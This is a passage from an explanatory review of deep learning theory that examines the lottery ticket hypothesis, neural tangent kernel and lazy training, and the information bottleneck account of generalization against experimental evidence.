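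Zhou and colleagues tested this idea by applying a mask to a network with random weights, without training the weights. An untrained network gets about 10% of MNIST digits right. With an ordinary pruning mask it got nearly 40% right, and with a better mask and weights of equal size it got 86%. They then used gradient descent to choose the mask while the weights stayed fixed. The best masked network reached 98.0% on MNIST, compared with 97.7% for a network with trained weights. On CIFAR-10, the best masked network reached 76.5%, compared with 78.3% for a trained one.

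The weights of these networks are untrained, but the masks contain a great deal of information from the training data. The masks of winning tickets do too, because several rounds of training determined which of the random starting weights to keep. The tickets' success therefore cannot be due only to lucky starting weights.

### The strong lottery ticket theorem

Zhou and colleagues' results led to a bolder idea, the strong lottery ticket hypothesis. It holds that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that is accurate without any training of its weights. According to *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026), earlier researchers found a subnetwork of a random Wide-ResNet50 that matched a smaller, trained network, ResNet-34, on ImageNet.

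Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proved a version of the idea. Take any target ReLU network F whose weights are within certain limits, and choose an error ε, however small. A random network that is twice as deep and wide enough then contains, with high probability, a subnetwork G such that:

|G(x) − F(x)| ≤ ε for every input x of length at most 1

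The required width grows only polynomially with the size of the target and with 1/ε. The subnetwork has as many weights as the target, up to a constant factor.

The proof builds each weight of the target network out of random weights. Suppose the target multiplies an input x by 0.3. A hidden ReLU unit with an incoming weight of 0.6 and an outgoing weight of 0.5 produces 0.3x when x is positive and zero otherwise. A unit with weights of −0.6 and −0.5 produces 0.3x when x is negative and zero otherwise. Keeping these two units' connections and removing the rest gives 0.3x for every input. Other pairs of weights with the same signs and a product near 0.3 work too. If each weight is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, about 6 in every 1,000 hidden units have the right signs for positive inputs and a product within 0.01 of 0.3, and about 6 others meet the same conditions for negative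 inputs. A wide random layer will almost certainly contain both kinds. The proof uses two random layers to build each layer of the target, so the random network has to be twice as deep.

*The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) cites later proofs for convolutional networks and examines the hypothesis for attention, the main component of Transformers.

The theorem shows that good subnetworks exist, but it does not describe training. Gradient descent changes the weights, while the subnetwork in the theorem keeps its random ones. The target can be a network that has memorized random labels, if its weights are within the theorem's limits, so a wide random network also contains subnetworks that generalize terribly. The existence of good subnetworks therefore cannot explain why training leads to a good network instead of a bad one. The theorem also does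 not show that a standard network contains a winning ticket in Frankle and Carbin's sense, because the random network has to be much larger than the target.

### Do tickets explain why large networks train well?

The conjecture that large networks succeed because they contain more tickets is untested, and the evidence from larger networks gives it little support. If lucky initial weights explained why ResNet-50 trains well, its pruned subnetwork should do much better with those weights than with new random ones. The difference was 0.3 points, and the subnetwork was still 2.4 points worse than the full network.

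In the rewinding experiments, a subnetwork of ResNet-50 could finish training alone once the full network had trained for a few epochs. The extra weights may therefore help by guiding the others through this early period, rather than by providing more chances of a lucky start. The experiments do not rule out the conjecture, since iterative magnitude pruning may have missed the real tickets. A direct test would have to change the number of candidate subnetworks without changing anything else about the network's size, and it is hard to see how to do that.

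The conjecture has some support in a very simple setting. In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) studied small networks in which they could identify the pattern of weights, or code, that represents each feature. The winning tickets preserved patterns that, before training, were already close to their final codes and interfered little with one another. Lucky initial weights therefore seem to matter in these networks, but the networks were built for the study, and the result may not carry over to larger ones.

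Research on language models has moved further from the idea of a single lucky subnetwork. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a pretrained model practises on problems whose answers a program can check. It reports that a random subset of the model's parameters, if large enough, reliably works for this training, so pretrained models contain many usable subnetworks. This does not test the original conjecture about randomly initialized networks, because pretraining has already made these models' weights useful.

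### Finding tickets before training

The practical hope was to prune a network before training it. Researchers have proposed several methods. One of them, SNIP, runs some training data through the untrained network and gives each weight a score:

score = |weight × gradient of the loss with respect to that weight|

SNIP estimates how much the loss would change if each weight were zero, and removes the weights with the lowest scores. GraSP is instead designed to keep the weights that help gradients flow through the network. SynFlow uses no data and is designed to avoid removing every weight in a layer.

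*Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) compared methods that prune before training, such as SNIP and SynFlow, with removing the smallest weights before or after training. In VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, SNIP and SynFlow could remove 59% of the weights without loss of accuracy, compared with 20% for random pruning and 93.1% for pruning after training. In ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, none of the methods that prune before training could remove more weights than random pruning without losing accuracy.

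Frankle and colleagues then randomly shuffled each mask within each layer, which changed which weights were kept but not how many. Accuracy stayed the same or improved for every method that prunes before training. Drawing new initial weights did not reduce accuracy either. The methods had found a reasonable number of weights to remove from each layer, but they had not identified which individual weights were important. Shuffling did reduce accuracy for masks made by pruning after training.

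The difficulty may lie in the untrained network rather than the methods. SNIP, SynFlow and the removal of small weights all worked better when Frankle and colleagues applied them partway through training, but they matched the full network only when applied nearly halfway through, if at all. Even masks from a fully trained network do worse on the initial weights, and shuffling those masks does no further harm. This suggests that, before training, larger networks contain little information about which weights will matter.

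Malach and colleagues' proof also implies that finding the best subnetwork of a random network is at least as hard as finding the best small network for a given dataset. Theorists believe that no efficient method can do this for every dataset. This is a worst-case result, so a method could still work well on ordinary data. But the savings might be modest even then, because common hardware gains little speed when the missing weights are scattered throughout a network.

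Researchers have so far failed to find a way to identify winning tickets before training with little computation. In *A Retrospective for "Lessons Learned from The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis"*, Frankle called his own methods "gratuitously inefficient" and described the original paper as scientific work with no direct applications. Jeffares and van der Schaar credit the hypothesis with influencing other ways to make networks more efficient, but they also quote what Frankle later said about the research area, in 2023: "I really don't think people should be working on lottery tickets". He added that the original paper still had lessons about how to do science.

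## Do neural networks learn like fixed kernel methods?

A 2018 theory shows that as a neural network's layers become infinitely wide, training turns into kernel regression, an older method that predicts by comparing each new input with the training examples. In this limit, the effects of individual weights' random starting values average out. The theorem is correct and fully describes training in that limit. But practical networks learn new internal features as they train, which cannot happen in the limit, and with enough data they usually outperform the corresponding kernel.

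### The kernel and the training equation

A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. A kernel method predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples:

f(x) = Σ cᵢK(x, xᵢ)

The kernel is fixed in advance, and training only sets the coefficients cᵢ. With squared loss this is easy, because the loss is convex and so has no poor local minima.

Any neural network also has a kernel. Let ∇f(x; w) be the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights, which lists how much the output for x would change if each weight rose slightly. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the inner product of these gradients at two inputs:

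K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w) · ∇f(x′; w)

The kernel's value for two inputs x and x′ is large when the same weights affect both outputs in the same direction, so a training step that raises the output for x also raises the output for x′.

The kernel appears as soon as one asks how training changes a network's outputs. Take the squared loss L = ½ Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², and let gradient descent take infinitely small steps. The weights then move according to

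dw/dt = −Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)∇f(xᵢ; w)

By the chain rule, the output for any input x changes at the rate ∇f(x; w) · dw/dt. Substituting the first equation gives

df(x)/dt = −Σ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

Each training example changes the output for x in proportion to its own error and its similarity to x, as measured by the kernel. This equation holds for a network of any width, but it is hard to use. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the kernel is a sum over all the weights, starts out random, and changes as the weights change.

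If the kernel stayed constant, the equation would be easy to solve. Let H be the matrix of kernel values between training examples, u(t) the network's outputs on those examples at time t, and y the correct answers. Then:

u(t) − y = e^(−Ht)(u(0) − y)

Each eigenvector of H is a pattern of errors across the training examples, and an error with that pattern shrinks as e^(−λt), where λ is the eigenvalue. If every eigenvalue is positive, the loss goes to zero. If the network's outputs start at zero, its final prediction for a new input is

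f(x) = k(x)ᵀH⁻¹y

where k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the training examples. This is the formula for kernel regression.

Suppose two training examples each have a kernel value of 2 with themselves and 1 with each other. If their correct answers are 1 and −1, the errors shrink with λ = 1, and 37% of the error remains at t = 1. If both answers are 1, the errors shrink with λ = 3, and 5% remains at the same time. Training is faster when similar examples have the same answer. With the answers 1 and −1, the formula reduces to K(x, x₁) − K(x, x₂), so a new input with kernel values of 1.6 and 0.9 gets a prediction of 0.7.

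### The infinite-width theorem

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) proved that, in the infinite-width limit, the kernel stays fixed throughout training. Its value at random initialization depends only on the network's depth, its activation function and the variance of its initial weights.

The proof assumes a fully connected network in which the sum entering each unit is divided by the square root of the number of units in the layer below. It also assumes that training takes infinitely small steps for a finite time on a finite data set, that the layers become infinitely wide one after another, and that the nonlinear function is smooth. The ReLU is not smooth, though Jacot and colleagues did not think smoothness was essential.

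A simple example shows why a wide network's kernel hardly changes during training. Suppose the network takes a single number as input and has no nonlinear function, so that f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aᵢbᵢx, where m is the number of hidden units and the weights start at random values with magnitudes of about 1. With 10,000 units, changing one weight by 1 changes the output at x = 1 by only about 0.01. But gradient descent changes all 20,000 weights together, so it can raise this output by 1 while moving a typical weight by only about 0.005. The weights hardly change, so the gradients and therefore the kernel hardly change either.

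In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) proved a version of the theorem that is closer to practice. It covers ReLU networks with layers of equal, finite width, trained until they converge. If the width exceeds some polynomial in the number of training examples and a few other quantities, and the initial outputs are small enough, the trained network's prediction for a given input is, with high probability, within any chosen error of the kernel's prediction.

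### What the theory seemed to explain

The theorem explained why gradient descent doesn't get stuck, one of the oldest questions about deep learning. The loss landscape of a very wide network may contain poor minima, but the weights never move far enough during training to reach one. Jacot and colleagues proved that the eigenvalues of H are all positive if the inputs have the same length and the nonlinear function is not a polynomial. Gradient descent then reaches zero training loss whatever the labels are, which fits the finding that networks can memorize random labels.

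The kernel formula gives the network's prediction for every new input, whereas capacity theory only limits the generalization gap. It also suggests why stopping training early can help. Training removes error patterns with large eigenvalues first, and Jacot and colleagues noted that those with small eigenvalues often consist mostly of noise.

Claiming that this theory explains practical deep learning goes a step further. Jacot and colleagues took part of that step when they called the limit "a powerful tool to understand the generalization properties" of neural networks. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, describe a series of papers, including some by Du, by Allen-Zhu and by Arora, that offered similar reasoning to explain why overparameterized networks train successfully. Malach, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning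 over Tangent Kernels*, considered the strongest version of the claim, that the kernel could explain all of deep learning's success, and concluded that it could not. Several researchers who had helped develop the theory also produced some of the best evidence against the broader claim.

The theorem alone does not establish that claim. Either the kernels of practical networks must also stay nearly constant during training, or a fixed kernel must at least predict as well as the trained network. Researchers have tested both conditions.

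### Lazy training

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that a constant kernel comes from the scale of the model's output, and not really from having many weights. They called this lazy training, in which the weights move so little that the network behaves like its linear approximation.

A model with a single weight can train lazily. Let its output be

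f(w) = α(w² − 1)

where α is a fixed scale. Training starts at w = 1, where the output is 0, and the target is 1. The derivative of the output is 2αw, so the kernel is 4α²w². Training ends when w² = 1 + 1/α, and by then the kernel has grown by a factor of 1 + 1/α.

With α = 1, the weight moves from 1 to 1.41 and the kernel doubles, from 4 to 8. With α = 100, the weight moves only to 1.005 and the kernel changes by 1%, from 40,000 to 40,400. The linear approximation around the starting weight is 2α(w − 1). When α = 1, it reaches the target of 1 at w = 1.5, where the true output is 1.25. When α = 100, it reaches the target at w = 1.005, where the true output is 1.0025, so the approximation is nearly exact.

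In wide networks, dividing the output by the square root of the width has the same effect as a large α. Other ways of scaling the output with width let features keep changing even at infinite width. Chizat and colleagues proved that many other models become lazy when their output starts at zero and its scale is large.

They then made practical networks lazy by multiplying their outputs by a large constant. As the constant grew, a VGG-11 network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell and then levelled off. They also trained wider networks with a multiplier of ten million. The wide VGG-11 reached 61.7% test accuracy in this lazy form and 89.7% with ordinary training. A wide ResNet reached 56.7% in lazy form and 91.0% with ordinary training. Both lazy networks did worse than an existing method with fixed random features, which scored 84.2%.

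Part of this gap comes from incomplete training. The lazy networks classified only 61% and 55% of their training images correctly, although in theory they should eventually have fitted them all. Chizat and colleagues explain that the linearized problem was badly conditioned, meaning that some error patterns have tiny eigenvalues and take extremely long to disappear. A fairer test would calculate the end result of lazy training directly, without running it.

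### Exact kernels against trained networks

Arora and colleagues did this for convolutional networks. They found an efficient way to compute the exact kernel of an infinitely wide network and applied the regression formula to all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They compared the results with ordinary networks of the same design with 1,024 channels per layer, and left out batch normalization, data augmentation and other additions that the kernel could not use. Some of the networks had global average pooling, which averages each feature over the whole image before the final layer. The table gives test accuracies:

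| Layers | Plain network | Its kernel | Network with pooling | Its kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0% | 64.5% | 63.8% | 70.5% |
| 4 | 60.2% | 65.5% | 80.9% | 75.9% |
| 6 | 64.1% | 66.0% | 83.8% | 76.7% |
| 11 | 69.5% | 65.9% | 82.9% | 77.4% |
| 21 | 75.6% | 64.1% | 83.3% | 77.1% |

The best kernel beat the previous accuracy record for a method with fixed features by about 10 points, and the kernels outperformed some of the shallower networks. But the best network was 6.3 points ahead of the best kernel. Going from 3 to 21 layers raised the plain network's accuracy by 15.6 points and lowered the kernel's by 0.4. Part of the network's gain may reflect a poor starting point, because the 3-layer network never fit all its training data.

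The kernel represents an infinitely wide network, and in these experiments it performed worse than a network with 1,024 channels. Arora and colleagues concluded that theories of this kind probably "cannot fully explain the success of neural networks yet".

Allen-Zhu and Li (2019), in *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?*, cite a wider gap on CIFAR-10, with 96% accuracy for a ResNet and 77% for the NTK. That comparison is less fair, because a standard ResNet has the additions that Arora and colleagues left out. They also cite 85% for a kernel built from random features, so the NTK was not the best fixed kernel for the task.

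The kernel does better when data is scarce. *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (2019) compares a 14-layer convolutional kernel with ResNet-34 on small random samples of CIFAR-10. With 320 training images, the kernel reached 36.6% accuracy and the network 33.2%. With 640, the kernel led by only a percentage point, and with 1,280 the network could overtake it. This fits the idea that the network's advantage comes from learning features from the data, since a few hundred images may be too few to learn good ones.

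### How the kernel changes during training

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured the kernel directly while they trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories. The kernel changed rapidly in the first few epochs and then more slowly, but it never settled, even with a constant learning rate.

To find out whether these changes were useful, they trained the network normally for a while, froze its kernel, and continued training with the network's linear approximation at that point. Freezing at the start gives the standard NTK method. Freezing after only three or four epochs cut the error to a third or less of the initial kernel's. A kernel frozen between epochs 30 and 90 did about as well as a network trained normally for all 200 epochs.

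In the same few epochs, training becomes stable in Frankle and colleagues' sense, meaning that copies of the network trained separately from then on end up in the same low-loss region. These epochs therefore shape both the kernel and the region where training ends, whereas the theory assumes that the kernel stays fixed throughout training.

The theorem assumes infinitely small steps, so the learning rate might explain the difference. Fort and colleagues tested this by repeating the comparison with a very low learning rate. Normal training still did better than the linear approximation when they linearized the network in the first few epochs, but the two gave similar results when they linearized it later. So a kernel can describe the later part of slow training reasonably well, provided the network has already learned that kernel.

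Cohen and colleagues measured a steady rise in sharpness, which is further evidence that the kernel changes. With squared loss, the sharpness of a lazy network is essentially the largest eigenvalue of H, up to a constant, so sharpness would stay fixed if the kernel did.

### Tasks that defeat fixed kernels

Experiments on CIFAR-10 leave open whether a better fixed kernel could perform as well as a neural network. Several theorems rule this out for particular tasks and also show what a network gains by changing its features.

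In a simple example from Wei and colleagues, each input has d coordinates, and only the first two determine the label. If the label is +1, the first coordinate is +1 or −1 and the second is 0. If the label is −1, the first is 0 and the second is +1 or −1. Every other coordinate is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Four hidden ReLU units are enough to solve the task, because they can compute |x₁| − |x₂|.

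The kernel of a fully connected network depends only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them. Here all inputs have the same length, so only the inner product x · x′ matters. The 1,000 coin-flip coordinates typically add or subtract about 32 from it, while the two informative coordinates contribute at most 1. Because the kernel is fixed, training cannot reduce the influence of the noisy coordinates on it, and the signal remains faint relative to the noise.

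Wei and colleagues proved that the kernel method's error rate stays above some fixed level unless the method has more than about d² training examples. A two-layer network with a small weight penalty needs only about d. The network result assumes that training finds the best possible weights. They proved that a noisy form of gradient descent does this for infinitely wide two-layer networks, but they didn't prove it for networks of ordinary width.

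Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem covers the training process as well. They considered functions made of a simple part and a smaller, more complicated part that builds on it:

H(x) = F(x) + c·G(F(x))

In their hardest cases, F is linear and G is a polynomial of degree k. They proved that stochastic gradient descent can train a three-layer residual network to learn such functions efficiently. The lower layer learns F approximately, and the upper layer uses the result to learn G. A kernel method has to learn the whole combination at once. If the network needs N examples to bring its error down to c^3.9, then for some data distributions and almost all functions of this type, any kernel method's error stays above c² even with about N^(k/2) examples, which is N^5 for a polynomial of degree 10.

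In these examples, a kernel could still learn part of the answer. Malach and colleagues looked for a task on which it would learn almost nothing. Each input is a string of bits, written as +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of a few of them. The learner is not given their positions. In some inputs, the bits are more likely to be +1, with an average of ½, which gives a weak hint about which bits are relevant. If three bits determine the answer, the product of the answer and a relevant bit averages 0.25 on those inputs, compared with 0.0625 for an irrelevant bit.

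A kernel gains little from this hint, so its predictions may be barely better than always answering zero. Malach and colleagues built a model that uses the same hint to learn which bits are relevant, then multiplies those bits and gets zero error. They designed the model for this purpose, and it is not a standard neural network, so the result is better evidence about gradient descent in general than about the networks engineers use.

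Malach and colleagues also proved a partial converse. If a model's outputs start at zero and gradient descent learns a task well, then the model's initial tangent kernel must do at least slightly better than a constant guess on that task. Under that condition, gradient descent builds on an advantage the kernel already has. The result doesn't hold when the initial outputs are not zero. They found a case where such a model succeeds but no kernel of reasonable size does usefully better than a constant guess.

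### Where the kernel description works

The kernel describes training best when a model already has good features. This is often the case in fine-tuning, where engineers take a model trained on a large data set and train it a little further for a specific task. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, using RoBERTa-base, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They compared fine-tuning with kernel regression that used the pretrained model's gradients, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per category.

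The kernel did about as well as fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks. With 16 examples per category, it classified film reviews as positive or negative with 88.3% accuracy, compared with 89.0% for fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues also tested whether the network's training was lazy by measuring how much the kernel changed and how well a linear approximation matched the fine-tuned network. Eight tasks met their thresholds, which they acknowledge choosing by hand. The thresholds were lenient, since the linear approximation had to account for only half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

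The kernel worked well when a prompt turned the task into filling in a blank, such as adding "It was" and a missing word after a film review. The model did something similar in pretraining, so it needs to change very little. On some tasks, the kernel trailed fine-tuning by up to 16 points without a prompt and by 3 with a prompt. But when the task was to sort questions by type and the prompt was just a colon, the kernel scored 56.0% and fine-tuning scored 80.3%.

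The kernel view also has a practical use in helping to explain LoRA, a popular method that fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights. Malladi and colleagues proved that, when fine-tuning is lazy, LoRA leaves the kernel almost unchanged and so should give nearly the same result as training all the weights. But the kernel in these experiments comes from a pretrained model, and its quality depends on features learned in pretraining. The results therefore support a kernel account of fine-tuning and agree with Fort and colleagues' finding that a learned kernel is much better than a random one.

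Some defenders go further and argue that lazy networks do learn features. Jacot and colleagues had already noted that each unit's activation barely changes in a very wide network, but the small changes add up across the layer. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that, even in the lazy regime, one can define features that evolve during training and reflect correlations in the data. This may be a reasonable use of the word "feature", but it doesn't affect the comparison with practical networks. As long as the kernel is constant, the trained network makes the same predictions as kernel regression, which fell short on CIFAR-10.

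*Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* concludes that using a fixed kernel to carry information from training examples to new inputs "cannot be the crux of deep learning". Zhao suggests that the kernel theory may explain why very wide networks converge, but perhaps not how they learn features. Jacot has since joined Simon and colleagues in treating the contrast between lazy training and feature learning as one of several simplified limits on which a broader theory could build.

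## Do networks generalize by compressing their inputs?

The information bottleneck theory attracted wide attention at about the same time as the kernel theory. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby proposed in 2017 that a network first fits its training data, then spends most of its training discarding irrelevant details of its inputs, and that it generalizes because it discards them. Other researchers soon found that this effect depended on the activation function and the method of measuring information, and that networks could generalize without it. A weaker idea, that trained networks group together inputs that need the same answer, has held up better.

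### Mutual information and the bottleneck

The entropy of a variable X, written H(X), is the average number of bits it takes to specify its value. The mutual information between X and another variable T is the number of those bits that T supplies:

I(X; T) = H(X) − H(X|T)

H(X|T) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows T. Suppose X is one of four equally likely photographs, of a black dog, a white dog, a black cat and a white cat, and the label Y is the species. H(X) is 2 bits. If a layer's activations T reveal only the species, they carry 1 bit about the photograph and 1 bit about the label. If they reveal the colour too, they carry 2 bits about the photograph but only 1 about the label.

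In 1999 Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek defined the best representation of X for predicting Y as the one that minimizes

I(X; T) − βI(T; Y)

where β sets how much prediction matters relative to compression. They named this trade-off the information bottleneck. With β = 2, the layer that keeps only the species scores −1 and the layer that keeps everything scores 0, so the first is better.

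Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky suggested in 2015 that deep networks learn by solving the information bottleneck problem layer by layer. Mutual information was an attractive measure for this because it stays the same under any reversible change to a layer's activations. Sharpness, however, can change when a network is reparametrized without changing its function, which was the objection to flat minima.

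### The two phases

In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tested the idea on a very small network. Its inputs were the 4,096 possible strings of 12 binary digits, each with one of two labels, and its layers narrowed from 12 units to 2. The hidden units used the S-shaped tanh function, whose outputs range from −1 to 1. To estimate mutual information, the researchers divided that range into 30 equal bins and recorded which bin each unit's output fell into. They repeated the training from 50 random starting points.

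The layers gained information about both the input and the label during a short fitting phase, then lost information about the input during a much longer compression phase. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to the noise in stochastic gradient descent. In their account, gradients from different batches mostly point in similar directions early in training but mostly differ later. The weights then move at random, which removes whatever information about the input the network does not need for a low training error. They considered compression "largely responsible" for the absence of overfitting in deep learning.

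Their evidence for that last step was mainly that compression and good generalization occurred together. But when they trained on only 5% of the data, the compression phase also removed information about the label.

The reception was enthusiastic. In Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Cracks Open the Black Box of Deep Learning* (2017), the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said the idea "may be the answer to a really major puzzle". A post on a research blog said the paper "fully justifies all of the excitement surrounding it". Tishby told Quanta Magazine that he had since seen both phases in a network with 330,000 connections trained on MNIST, and was "completely convinced now that this is a general phenomenon". In the same article, Andrew Saxe objected that some very large networks seemed to generalize without a long compression phase.

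### The binning artefact

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the original result with Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's own code. They then replaced tanh with the ReLU, which most practical networks used. Information about the input rose in every ReLU layer with no compression phase, yet the network still generalized well. Larger networks trained on MNIST also showed compression with tanh but not with ReLU.

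Saxe and colleagues traced the difference to the way binning treats saturated units, meaning units whose outputs have reached the flat ends of the S-shaped curve. A single unit is enough to show the effect. Let its input be −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies either tanh or the ReLU, and an observer sorts the outputs into bins 0.5 wide, so that four bins cover the range of tanh. Training often increases the weight, with these results:

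| Weight | Tanh outputs | Measured information with tanh | Measured information with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ±0.05, ±0.15 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | ±0.24, ±0.64 | 2 bits | 0.8 bits |
| 5 | ±0.987, ±0.9999994 | 1 bit | 1.5 bits |

At a weight of 0.5, the four tanh outputs occupy four bins, which gives 2 bits. At a weight of 5, saturation pushes them into the two outermost bins, which gives 1 bit. The measured information rises and then falls, as in the two phases, but the four outputs remain distinct at every weight, so the unit has lost no information about its input. Using 30 bins would not prevent the fall, because the outermost bins would still contain every output beyond ±0.93. The ReLU has no upper limit, so a larger weight spreads the outputs for positive inputs further apart and the measured information does not drop.

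Saxe and colleagues also tested whether noise in the gradients causes compression, as had been proposed. They trained tanh networks by gradient descent on the full training set, with no random batches, and these compressed about as much as networks trained with them. Compression therefore doesn't require noise in the gradients.

Compression proved neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalization. Linear networks generalized well without compressing, while tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed and still overfitted. Saxe and colleagues also described linear networks that compute the same function, and so generalize equally well, but differ in mutual information once noise is added to make it finite. Dinh and colleagues had raised much the same problem with sharpness.

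One experiment by Saxe and colleagues partly supported the theory. They trained a linear network on 30 inputs that affected the answer and 70 that did not. The network's information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, even though its information about the whole input kept rising. So a network can discard irrelevant information without compressing its input overall. But this happened while the network was fitting the data, not in a separate phase afterwards.

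### Tishby's reply

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby posted a reply on the review site OpenReview while the critique was still under review, titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together" (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2022, *Information Bottleneck*). They wrote that the critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly", and presented a ReLU network that did show both phases. Saxe and colleagues repeated their measurements with two other estimators and still found no compression phase in ReLU networks. Noshad and colleagues later applied another estimator to a ReLU network of the kind used in the critique, and found both phases.

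Tishby kept to the theory, and his tutorial slides from the following year (Tishby, 2018) list the convergence of a network's layers to the information bottleneck's theoretical limit as one of the main results. Other researchers were divided. In an article in Communications of the ACM, Tomaso Poggio of MIT said the theory "may be wrong" and that, even if right, it could not explain what is puzzling about deep networks, while Stefano Soatto of UCLA called Tishby's ideas "substantially correct" apart from some technical details.

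Tishby also told Quanta Magazine that the theory "gives a complete characterization of the problems that can be learned". He meant problems such as vision, where a network can remove noise from the input without harming its answers, as opposed to logical problems, where changing one variable can change the result. Modular addition looks like a counterexample. Changing either number alone always changes the answer, yet small Transformers learn it almost perfectly in the grokking experiments.

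### What the measurements tracked

The deeper cause of the argument over estimators was that the true mutual information in a tanh network does not change in any useful way during training. With its weights fixed, such a network always produces the same activations for the same input. If the inputs vary continuously, so do the activations, which can carry infinitely many bits because their precision is unlimited. If there are finitely many inputs, almost any setting of the weights gives each one its own pattern of activations. The pattern then identifies the input, so the mutual information equals H(X), which is 12 bits throughout training in the original experiment.

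Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, recomputed the original network's curves with smaller and smaller bins, and the curves approached this constant. The rise and fall that both sides had plotted was therefore an estimation error. Mutual information is unchanged by reversible transformations, which had made it attractive but is also why it fails here. Squeezing outputs towards −1 and 1 is reversible, so it destroys no information, however close together the outputs end up. Saxe and colleagues, in the 2019 journal version of their paper, likewise attribute the original findings to the assumptions used to get a finite estimate.

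Goldfeld and colleagues still thought the measured fall in mutual information reflected something real. To find out what, they added a little random noise to every hidden unit as part of the network itself, which makes the mutual information finite and lets it vary. Small amounts of noise did not hurt accuracy. For example, a convolutional network made about 50 errors on MNIST's validation images with or without noise of standard deviation 0.05.

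Goldfeld and colleagues added noise to Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's tanh network and found that information about the input did fall during training. Plots of the activations showed that it fell when activations for inputs of the same class moved close together, because the noise then made them harder to tell apart. Binning detects the same clustering in a network without noise, because activations that are close together fall into the same bins. Saturation is a common cause of clustering but not the only one. Goldfeld and colleagues also found compression in a linear network and constructed a small example in which a variant of the ReLU compresses, so Saxe and colleagues' rule about activation functions has exceptions.

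The evidence that clustering causes generalization is weak. Goldfeld and colleagues trained the same tanh network with a penalty that kept its weights from growing, so that few units saturated. Compression almost disappeared, and test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the penalty. Without the penalty, test loss began to rise after about 3,200 epochs, while two layers were still compressing. The experiment shows that a network can generalize with almost no measured compression, but it doesn't prove that clustering is irrelevant, because the penalty may have helped for other reasons.

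### Exact measurements

Lorenzen and colleagues removed the estimation problem by training networks whose activations could take at most 256 values each. Because the rounding was part of the network's computation, they could calculate mutual information exactly. On the original task, the tanh network compressed in its output layer and last hidden layer, while mutual information stayed nearly constant in most of its other layers. The ReLU network compressed only in its output layer. Both sides had therefore reported behavior that can occur.

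The MNIST result is stronger evidence against the theory as an explanation of practical networks. A ReLU network that narrowed to two hidden units showed small compression phases but reached only about 90% accuracy. Wider networks exceeded 95% and kept practically all the information about their inputs throughout training, even with the rounding, so compression cannot explain their higher accuracy.

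Studies with other estimators have had inconsistent results. Lorenzen and colleagues list 21, of which six observed a compression phase, six did not and nine had mixed results. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, 2019) reports that some ReLU networks compressed and others didn't, depending on their random starting weights, and that compression sometimes came before fitting. The average over 50 sets of starting weights had no distinct phases. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports no compression phase in standard convolutional networks, even with tanh.

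Shwartz-Ziv's position has softened. His thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), includes a version of the 2017 paper in which the sentence about overfitting reads "We suspect that this helps avoid overfitting in deep networks". *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review he wrote with Yann LeCun, calls the results on compression inconsistent. It also cites a finding that a fall in mutual information is essentially geometric compression, which is close to Goldfeld and colleagues' interpretation.

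### Weaker versions

*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) keeps the idea of compression but changes how it is measured. It grants that ReLU networks generalized well without a compression phase under the standard measure, and replaces that measure with one based on synergy, the predictive power that inputs have together but not separately. For example, neither of two random bits alone reveals whether they differ, but together they do. The new measure shows compression phases in a wide range of cases where the standard one shows none. This may be a better definition, but as with the old one, its defenders still need to show that changing the amount of compression changes generalization.

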